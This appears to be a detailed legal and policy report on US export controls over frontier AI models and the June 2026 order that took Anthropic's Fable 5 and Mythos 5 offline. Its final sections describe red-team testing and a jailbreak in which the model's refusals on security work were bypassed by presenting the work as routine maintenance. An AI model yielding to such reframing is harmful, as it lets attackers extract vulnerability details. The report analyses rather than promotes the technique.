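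Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That is a more natural basis for controlling a frontier model, and BIS could strengthen it by putting models back on the list. This part of the argument is the easiest for the government to fix, but fixing it would settle only whether the model is controlled, not whether a customer who uses it from abroad receives it.

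#### Does using the model release it?

Seeing what a model can do teaches a user very little about how to build one. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, source code or design, so Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call use a release of the model's technology. BIS's own statements about potential access support that view.

The government could point to the deemed-export rule, which covers "otherwise transferring" technology as well as releasing it. That phrase might be broader than "releasing", but a model that stays on its server has not obviously been transferred to anyone. The government could also compare an account password to access information. But the rule on access information applies only when the password causes a release of the technology, and a customer's password gives access to the chat window, not the weights.

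The better argument for counting foreign use as an export is distillation, in which a foreign company trains its own model on Claude's outputs and can gain many of Claude's abilities without the weights. On this view, giving access amounts to releasing the model gradually. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, because it has often complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models.

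Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, though this takes a lot of effort and the results are imperfect. BIS knows this, and it still doesn't treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export of the source code. It is hard to see why an answer should then count as a release of the model just because answers can be used to distill it.

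The comparison is persuasive, but it has limits. BIS wrote the object-code exclusion into its rules and could treat AI models differently. The exclusion also doesn't cover object code that leaves the country. A user in Berlin is better protected because no code reaches them.

Even if distillation counted as release, that would not justify the June order. Distillation takes a great many questions, usually from accounts the developer can recognize by their volume or pattern. A dentist in Lyon who asks ten questions a day is not copying the model. The argument supports a license requirement for customers who collect answers in bulk, or for companies that build competing models. Both groups are much smaller than all foreign nationals.

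#### Is foreign use then an export?

If using a model did release its technology, use by foreigners inside the United States would be a deemed export, because that is how the rule defines releasing technology to them. The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to users abroad, so for them the government must show that something controlled left the country. The model stays in the United States and only its answers leave, most of which are uncontrolled material such as recipes, summaries and spreadsheets.

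Members of Congress also seem to have thought that the law didn't cover remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to add it. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that existing controls do not apply to remote access and called this "a major loophole", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, said more cautiously that the law doesn't "explicitly" cover remote access. A court would not treat this evidence as decisive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to clarify what they think the law already means. Still, the House vote makes it awkward for the government to have claimed this power in June.

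### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests a way around the problem of release. The EAR define technology by its content, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop or use something the EAR cover, such as equipment or software for conducting cyberattacks, the answer may itself be controlled technology. The user has clearly received the answer, so this argument doesn't depend on whether they have received the model.

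This theory is the most promising for a government worried about particular dangers, but it doesn't fit the June order well. The letter listed two models, but no particular answers or controlled items those answers might help someone build. An answer also doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Harvard Law Review points out that a ban on all use would therefore cover potential access to future answers, and BIS has said that potential access isn't release.

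According to Rozenshtein, Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The order's legality therefore depends partly on how well those safeguards work. If the filters catch nearly every request for attack code, the government has a case for regulating the remainder, but a broader ban is easier to defend if anyone can get past them in an afternoon.

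The theory could also hinder defenders. A telecoms company in Madrid might ask a model to find flaws in its own network software and prove that they are real. The answer would also show how to break in. If such answers are controlled technology, the developer might need a license to send them to the company. Project Glasswing consists largely of this kind of work, so BIS would have to make an exception for it or issue licenses quickly.

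### Four cases

A Canadian engineer works for a developer in San Francisco and handles the weights of an unreleased model. If she has a green card, there is no deemed export, because BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents. If she is on a temporary work visa, the developer probably releases technology to her when she opens the weights, and so makes an export to Canada. That export would need a license only if the rules required one for sending that technology to Canada, or if a letter like the June one required it.

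The developer's one decent counterargument is that weights resemble object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes, because they are numbers that a computer runs and no person can read. But BIS classified weights as technology in its old list entry for them, 4E091, where the "E" stands for technology. Rozenshtein also regards weights as the technology itself. The government would probably win this case, but its chances would be less certain if the engineer had permission to open the weights and never did.

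If a bank in Berlin asks a model in Virginia to summarize a loan agreement, there is no export under BIS's advisory opinions, because the bank receives no code and can't download the model. If the bank instead asked for a working attack on its payment system, the answer might be controlled technology. In that case, the developer would be the exporter of the answer, but not of the model. If the developer had placed the model's weights in a Frankfurt data center, the export would have happened when the weights arrived there, before the bank sent a prompt.

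In the simplest case, a developer copies its model's weights to a server in Tokyo. This is an export because the file has left the United States and section 734.13 covers a transmission "in any manner". It is an export even if the developer still controls the server and no one in Japan looks at the file. Calling the weights object code doesn't change that. The export may be legal without a license. Moving the weights from Tokyo to Singapore later would be a reexport.

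A consultant in Chicago, a US citizen, emails a model's answer to a colleague in Spain. The developer has exported nothing, because it gave the answer to an American in America. Whether the consultant has exported anything controlled depends on what the answer contains. A summary of Spanish tax law would not need a license, but detailed instructions for building a piece of controlled equipment could need one, just as if the consultant had written them. The consultant may not know that the text is controlled, and the answer may not include a warning. Instructions that come straight from a public textbook are probably outside the EAR. But a model can also combine public facts into something that nobody has published, and the rules give little guidance on that.

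### Sanctions law as an alternative

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the government another set of powers over dealings with foreigners. The president can use it after declaring a national emergency, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers many of the sanctions imposed under it. Sanctions can cover services as well as goods, and OFAC's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. Treasury therefore would not have to classify the use of a model from abroad as an export in order to restrict it.

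However, Congress limited the act through the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using it to control "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably qualify. A model's answer is text, often on the same subjects as a book or a newspaper, and blocking it worldwide looks a lot like what Congress wanted to prevent. The government could reply that OFAC's exception concerns materials that already exist, while a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. That reply is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the government's claim under export law, which would require treating answers that don't exist yet as already released.

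Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, is poorly suited to restricting allies' use of American models because the government designed it for imports that foreign adversaries could exploit. Under the order, agencies decide which countries or people are adversaries, and it would be strange to include Germany or Japan. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

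Sanctions would work better against a named target. If the government wanted to stop one Chinese laboratory from using American models, a ban on providing services to that laboratory would avoid the debate about release, although the laboratory could still invoke the Berman Amendment. Sanctions law is probably a weaker basis than export law for a ban on all foreigners. Commerce also can't use OFAC's power over services, because that power comes from a different statute.

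### The Remote Access Security Act

The simplest solution would be for Congress to state that Commerce can control remote use. The US House's *Remote Access Security Act* would do this by adding "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a country. Remote access would mean that a foreign person uses a network connection to reach an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

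If the bill became law, Commerce could require a license for remote use and punish people who provide it without one, but the bill would not itself restrict any model. Whether a prompt releases a model's technology would no longer matter much. The bank in Berlin would be covered if the Secretary made the necessary finding about the model. Baker McKenzie expects the need for a finding to leave some cloud services outside the controls.

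The bill's supporters talked mainly about China and chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, summed up the idea as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, said that the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But the text applies to any foreign person and has no list of countries, so a future administration could use it against users in allied states. It also doesn't require the connection to cross a border. A Canadian at a bank in New York who uses a model on a server in Oregon would fit the definition, because they are a foreign person reaching an item from a different location.

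In exchange, Congress would get some oversight, because Commerce would have to keep two committees informed about planned rules, including the security risk and the effect on the economy. But the committees could not block the rules, and the bill does not require Commerce to give a developer or its customers a hearing before it cuts off access. The bill would settle most of the argument about authority but would not resolve the complaints about fairness that existed in June.

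The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the same committee. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

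### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, tried to get an answer from a court. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers who worked from Canada. On June 23, 2026, it sued the US government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

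Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials. To show that the government had caused its loss, Legion said Anthropic had cut it off only under threat of enforcement.

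The argument about classifications was correct, but Commerce could have answered that an "is informed" letter doesn't require a classification. Legion's better argument was that using the model didn't release anything. Its Canadian developers would have been a good test case, since they were ordinary users in an allied country with no apparent link to military intelligence and no access to the weights.

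The court never ruled on any of this. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and the case was dismissed. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said that companies building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers wrote clear rules. The November chip rule didn't set clear rules for models, so a developer that receives another letter like the one in June will still have to obey it or risk penalties to find out whether it was lawful.

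## Country-by-country rules for exporting model weights

For most export controls, the government publishes a list that defines a class of items and sets a rule for each destination, so an exporter can look up the answer before signing a contract. A company that receives a letter like the one in June learns the rule only when the letter arrives. The United States has published such rules for model weights only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS never enforced that rule, but the text shows in detail how a government might decide which countries can hold a copy of a frontier model.

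### Which models the rule covered

The rule created a new classification for weights, ECCN 4E091 (an ECCN is an item's number on the Commerce Control List). The entry covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A closed-weight model is one whose developer has not published the weights. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. 25,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second would need nearly four months to reach the threshold.

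Weights that anyone could download were exempt. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) likewise describes the control as one on closed-weight models. A license requirement would achieve little for a file already on thousands of computers. Open models also affected whether closed models were controlled. Under a note to the entry, BIS did not control a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose a closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It was controlled if matching the best open model would take 2 × 10^26. If a better open model raised that figure to 4 × 10^26, the closed model could be exported wherever the general rules allowed.

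The threshold could therefore rise whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a stronger model. This was sensible, because withholding a model does little good when rivals can download its equal. The control would also have narrowed as open models improved, and developers had to estimate "the number needed" to match a competitor's model. A developer that was unsure could ask BIS to confirm that the entry did not cover its model.

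Training compute is only a rough measure of danger, because a small model made by distillation can be very capable and still fall below the compute threshold. But regulators can check compute more easily than they can measure a model's ability to write attack code, and developers know how much compute they used before they have tested the model.

The rule also covered some models made abroad. If a French company trained a model above the threshold in a data center with advanced American chips, the weights were subject to US export rules wherever the company sent them. The same was true of a modified version of a covered model, such as one a customer had trained further on its own documents.

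### The groups of countries

The rule that BIS (2025) added to the EAR required a license to send covered weights to any country. Its exceptions created three groups.

The top group was the United States and 18 close partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. All other countries were in the middle group, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

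A middle-group country generally had a quota for chips. BIS would presume approval up to a total of 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country that gave the US government suitable assurances could get up to twice as much. Weights had no quota, since one copy is enough to make any number of others. The rules for weights depended instead on where the recipient had its headquarters. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies from the top group receive weights without a license in any country outside the bottom group, if they stored the weights securely. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the top group.

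This test resembles the ownership rule that Anthropic adopted later in 2025, but it was much stricter about which countries qualified. Anthropic sells hosted access to Polish companies, but under the Diffusion Rule a Polish company would probably have been refused the weights, even if it wanted to keep them in Germany.

The rule was milder than the June 2026 order in two other respects. First, it exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees, of any nationality, of companies based in the top group. An American developer could therefore let an Indian researcher on its permanent staff work on the weights without a license. Rozenshtein warns that a control without such an exemption would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. Second, approved data-center operators could offer models through an API. Under the rule, this would change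 only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

### Conditions for storing weights abroad

A company using the exception had to keep the weights in a data center that met BIS's security standards for large chip installations. The baseline was FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The operator also had to install hardware and software to detect tampering and prepare for an attempt to seize the chips.

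The conditions included having no windows in the server areas and having either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion-detection system with a response within 15 minutes. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026, to meet the security standards, eight months after most of the rule was due to apply.

These conditions may have been the most useful part of the rule for weights. A country's place on the list indicates little about how well a particular data center there can prevent theft, and a poorly guarded data center in Paris could be a greater danger than a well-guarded one in São Paulo. The rule therefore applied the same storage standards in both places.

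### An example: one model, three destinations

Suppose an American developer has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no published model comes close to it. The developer wants to put a copy in its own data centers in France, Brazil and China. The table shows what the Diffusion Rule would have required for each country, and how the requirements would have changed if the recipient were a local company.

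| Location | American company's own data center | Local company's data center |
|---|---|---|
| France | No license, if storage is secure | No license, if storage is secure |
| Brazil | No license, if storage is secure | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| China | License needed | License needed, with a presumption of denial |

The first column is the same for France and Brazil because the American company is headquartered in a top-group country. No one can use the exception in China. The written presumption of denial applies only to recipients headquartered outside the top group, so it doesn't strictly cover an American company in Shanghai, but BIS would very probably have refused the application anyway.

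The developer would also need chips to run the model, and these were harder to get into Brazil than into France. The most convenient route was a standing approval for data-center operators from the top group, which limited where they could put their computing power. If the developer owned the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips, it could place no more than 70,000 of them in Brazil (7 percent) and 250,000 in all countries outside the top group (25 percent). As an American company, it also had to keep at least half of them in the United States. The cap on chips in Brazil limited how many Brazilians the developer could serve from there, even though it could export the weights freely.

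### Arguments for and against the rule

In the rule's preamble, BIS justified the controls by citing US intelligence assessments that AI models could support advanced military applications, cyber operations and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. A model trained on chemical or biological data, for example, might help someone through steps they would otherwise get wrong. BIS also accepted that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits if approved organizations used them under secure conditions. The rule tried to limit misuse while preserving these benefits by letting weights move within a group of companies that the US government thought it could rely on. Such caution is even more appropriate for weights than for chips, because a government can stop further chip shipments but can't recall weights that have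 been copied.

A list also gives exporters advance notice. The preamble points out that the Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". A company could tell from the Diffusion Rule what it had to do in each country, and it had about four months to prepare and send comments.

Industry objected mainly to the restrictions on chips. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, said on the day BIS announced the rule that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The Trump administration largely agreed. Its Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO, and said it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so it is hard to argue that it had already stifled innovation. The worry about competition is more serious.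 A middle-group country that can't buy enough American chips has a reason to build its data centers with Chinese ones, and American models may then lose customers too.

Countries outside the top group had a different complaint. The list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and 13 of NATO's 32. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states had a mutual defense treaty with the United States but were grouped with countries that had no alliance with it. The European Commission publicly objected that the rule restricted some member states and their companies but not others. A bank in Munich could receive weights that a bank in Warsaw could not, although both operate in the EU's single market.

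The restrictions on weights alone probably had little practical effect on these countries. Developers of the best closed models rarely give foreign companies copies of the weights, and the rule still allowed hosted access. But being placed in the middle group also sent a political message, and the rule gave no clear way into the top group. A government could get a larger chip quota by offering assurances, but that didn't change how BIS treated its companies' applications for weights.

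A better rule for weights might have kept the storage conditions and judged recipients individually, with whether a country is an ally as one factor among several. That would have been slower and required more staff at BIS, but few companies would have applied, because few organizations outside the developers and their cloud partners have both a use for a frontier model's weights and the computing power to run it.

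### The withdrawal and what replaced it

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would drop the rule. The same day, it warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration was relaxing its limits on American exports while discouraging other countries from buying Chinese alternatives.

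The legal position remained unclear for 18 months. One version of the announcement said BIS had "announced" the rescission, and another said BIS had "initiated" it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO decided in May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was such a rule, because it applied to every exporter and had no end date or further procedure attached. Commerce had argued that the policy was only an early step toward a new regulation. The decision didn't restore enforcement, but it meant that Commerce had set aside a published regulation without giving Congress the chance to review the change.

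In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) explained that the promise of non-enforcement did not cover advanced chips for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, because the license requirement for those exports predated the Diffusion Rule.

BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the rule as a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI abroad.

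On November 19, 2026, BIS formally ended the control on model weights in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made advanced chips. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

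Chip exports are still subject to country lists. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt, though the exporter must report the shipments. The old list sorted countries mostly by how close their ties with Washington were, but the new one is based on evidence or suspicion of smuggling and includes Thailand, a US treaty ally.

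No rule has replaced 4E091 for weights. The American developer in the example can now copy its model to France or Brazil without a list-based license and without meeting any federal storage standard written for weights. Its data center in Brazil can receive chips if the exporter reports them. No entry on the control list names model weights anymore, even for exports to China, although general bans on certain recipients and military uses still apply, and BIS can impose a requirement on a single company by letter. A developer that wants to know in advance where it can send its weights has less guidance than it had in January 2025.

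### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's main policy toward friendly countries has been to sell them more American AI. On July 23, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14320, which required the Commerce Department to set up a program within 90 days to promote American AI abroad. The department launched it on October 21, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

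The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a buyer needs to use AI. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a consortium (a group of companies) must be able to deliver all five layers of a package: hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors. For instance, one consortium might sell a hospital system in Kenya servers, a way to organize its patient records, a model, protection against intruders and software for reading scans. The developer could keep the weights and provide hosted access to the model, or install a copy in the buyer's data center.

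An "anchor member" leads each consortium and submits its proposal. Foreign companies can join unless they are in a country of concern or are owned or controlled by someone from one. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is currently the only such country. A company from Poland or Brazil, which the Diffusion Rule would have put in the middle group, can therefore help to sell the American package.

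Approval works roughly like this:

1. A consortium sends its proposal to the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports. The call for proposals described by Baker Botts opened a 90-day window on April 1, 2026.
2. The secretaries of state, defense and energy and the White House science office evaluate it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.
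3. If the package is approved, the government adds it to a catalog for foreign buyers, and American officials abroad help to promote it.

Approved consortia get faster export license reviews and priority for federal credit, but they still need export licenses. For example, if a package includes advanced chips for a Malaysian company's data center, the consortium needs a license for the chips. Foreign governments don't have to buy anything from an approved consortium, and the buyer's own law still applies.

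Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 6, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-November Commerce had selected 33 consortia for what it now called the American SI Exports program, with "SI" standing for super intelligence. Nineteen companies lead these consortia, so some lead more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them. So far the government has approved a list of sellers and their packages, so the number of foreign buyers will be a better measure of success.

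Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry mainly that the government may simply approve deals that companies would have made without it. They want Washington to use the program as economic statecraft. The criticism is fair, because Microsoft can find customers in Germany without a government catalog. The program would add more in countries where buyers lack credit or where a Chinese supplier is offering a complete system at a low price. It would also be more attractive if buyers could trust that the model in the package would keep working. Winter-Levy and Tawil published their article on June 11, 2026, the day before the order to Anthropic.

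### European and international lists

Other governments have mostly left model weights off their export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that includes the United States, Japan, Russia and most of the EU, agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items. The lists are not binding and take effect only through each member's own laws. Every member must consent to a change, so Russia's membership has made it hard to add items since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

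The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 takes much of its control list from Wassenaar. Neither list had an entry for model weights when BIS created one, 4E091. The regulation already treats sending technology abroad electronically as an export, so European governments would not need a new legal theory to control weights if they added them to the list. They can already require a license for an unlisted item if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in an embargoed country. A member state can also add national controls for reasons of public security.

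A French developer that sends its weights to an ordinary customer in Brazil would therefore probably not need a European license. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have needed a US license if it had trained a covered model on American chips, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

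## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, when BIS was not enforcing any rule on frontier models. Both were offline by the night of Friday, June 12, because a letter to one company had imposed export controls, which lasted 18 days.

In an earlier, separate dispute with the Trump administration, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic was challenging the label in court when the export order arrived, so it was easy to suspect that the order was politically motivated.

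### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic expected people to attack Fable 5's safeguards and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testers from the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. It therefore set its filters to block a lot of harmless security work too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

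It is uncertain whether the government had agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. A person close to the company made a stronger claim to Reuters, that the government had approved the release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

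On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. This makes it less likely that Amazon gave the warning for commercial reasons, though it could have been sincere and still overstated the risk. Amazon wouldn't discuss its conversations with governments. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

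Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", but did not say what the threat was. Anthropic left them up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

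Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a quicker response in October, saying that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back the model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). His account is consistent with the other one only if Anthropic's final refusal came after about 3:20 p.m.

### What the letter required

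Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Commerce didn't publish it, but reporters saw copies. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports and applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

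The order therefore covered a hospital in Toronto, a Spanish graduate student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. It changed least for people in China and Russia, because Anthropic already refused to serve those countries.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technology. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power.

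The first provision shows that Lutnick feared a hostile military might use the models, but not why he thought this was likely. The letter gave no supporting facts. Mayer Brown thinks the fear had some basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities.

The best argument for including allies is that a ban limited to hostile countries would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could use an account in Denmark or pay a Dane to open one. But the officer could also pay an American, and Lutnick's order, which heavily burdened allied users, did nothing about Americans who passed on a model's answers.

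### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS normally creates a license requirement by publishing a rule for all exporters. With an "is informed" letter, it privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, without a public comment period. The company can stop the export or apply for a license, and can't later claim it didn't know about the requirement.

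BIS sent such letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about certain sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). According to Just Security, the letters usually concern exports to specific buyers, and BIS often follows them with public restrictions. A letter makes sense when a shipment is about to reach a weapons program, because a published rule might take months and warn the buyer. It is harder to justify for a product that hundreds of millions of people can use, because a letter sent to the maker gives those users no notice.

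The process inside the government is also shorter, because the other departments that review license applications don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had gone out without an interagency review. Restoring a customer's access would thus have required more agencies to agree than removing it had.

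### Why Americans lost access too

The order was about foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. People register with details such as an email address, which doesn't show citizenship. R Street points out that users can also disguise their location with widely available software. Knowing a user's location wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic needed a license to serve a German in Chicago but not her American neighbor. The phrase "any destination worldwide", read literally, might even have covered an American using the models from Berlin, although Anthropic said the order was about foreign nationals.

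Business accounts were just as difficult, since a single account can serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for a few vetted partners by asking each to certify that only Americans would use it. But many of those partners were large companies with international staff, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if one of them made a mistake. Turning both models off for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

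### The government's account and Anthropic's

The government and Anthropic agree that Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard and that Anthropic kept the model online, but they disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's account on X the day after the order, as Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports. Anthropic gave its version in its June 12 statement.

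| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the researchers find? | A way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos | A narrow technique that revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known |
| How dangerous was it? | Serious, because it could let someone operate a cyberweapon | Not very, because other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak |
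| What did officials want? | For Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model | A takedown within 90 minutes, without details of the threat |
| Why did the model stay up? | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | A narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a widely used model |
| Why did Commerce act? | As a reluctant last resort, unrelated to earlier disputes | Because of a misunderstanding, and without a fair process |

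Other officials criticized the company's behavior, and one blamed its "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is right, Commerce was responding to Anthropic's attitude as well as to the danger of the model. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

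#### How serious was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Kahn, Fable 5 had refused to do certain security work but did it when the researchers presented it as routine maintenance. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could learn about the flaw by asking for a repair. Moussouris argued that defenders need this ability and that the government had overreacted. She wasn't fully independent, since Anthropic chose her, but she had also advised the government on cybersecurity and worked for Microsoft.

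Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested on that task could do the same. The company hadn't mentioned this code in its June 12 statement, which described the demonstration only as finding minor flaws. That statement was therefore a little too reassuring, though the code doesn't seem to have given attackers anything new.

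On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument. As Moussouris described it, the jailbreak did not unlock the abilities that made Mythos exceptional, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack, and this makes Sacks's claim about a cyberweapon much weaker. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. That may be a good reason to worry about Mythos-class models, but it doesn't show that this jailbreak gave anyone Mythos-class help.

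Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If officials had evidence of Chinese access, it would explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence much better than Amazon's report does. In that case, better filters on Fable 5 would have solved only part of the problem.

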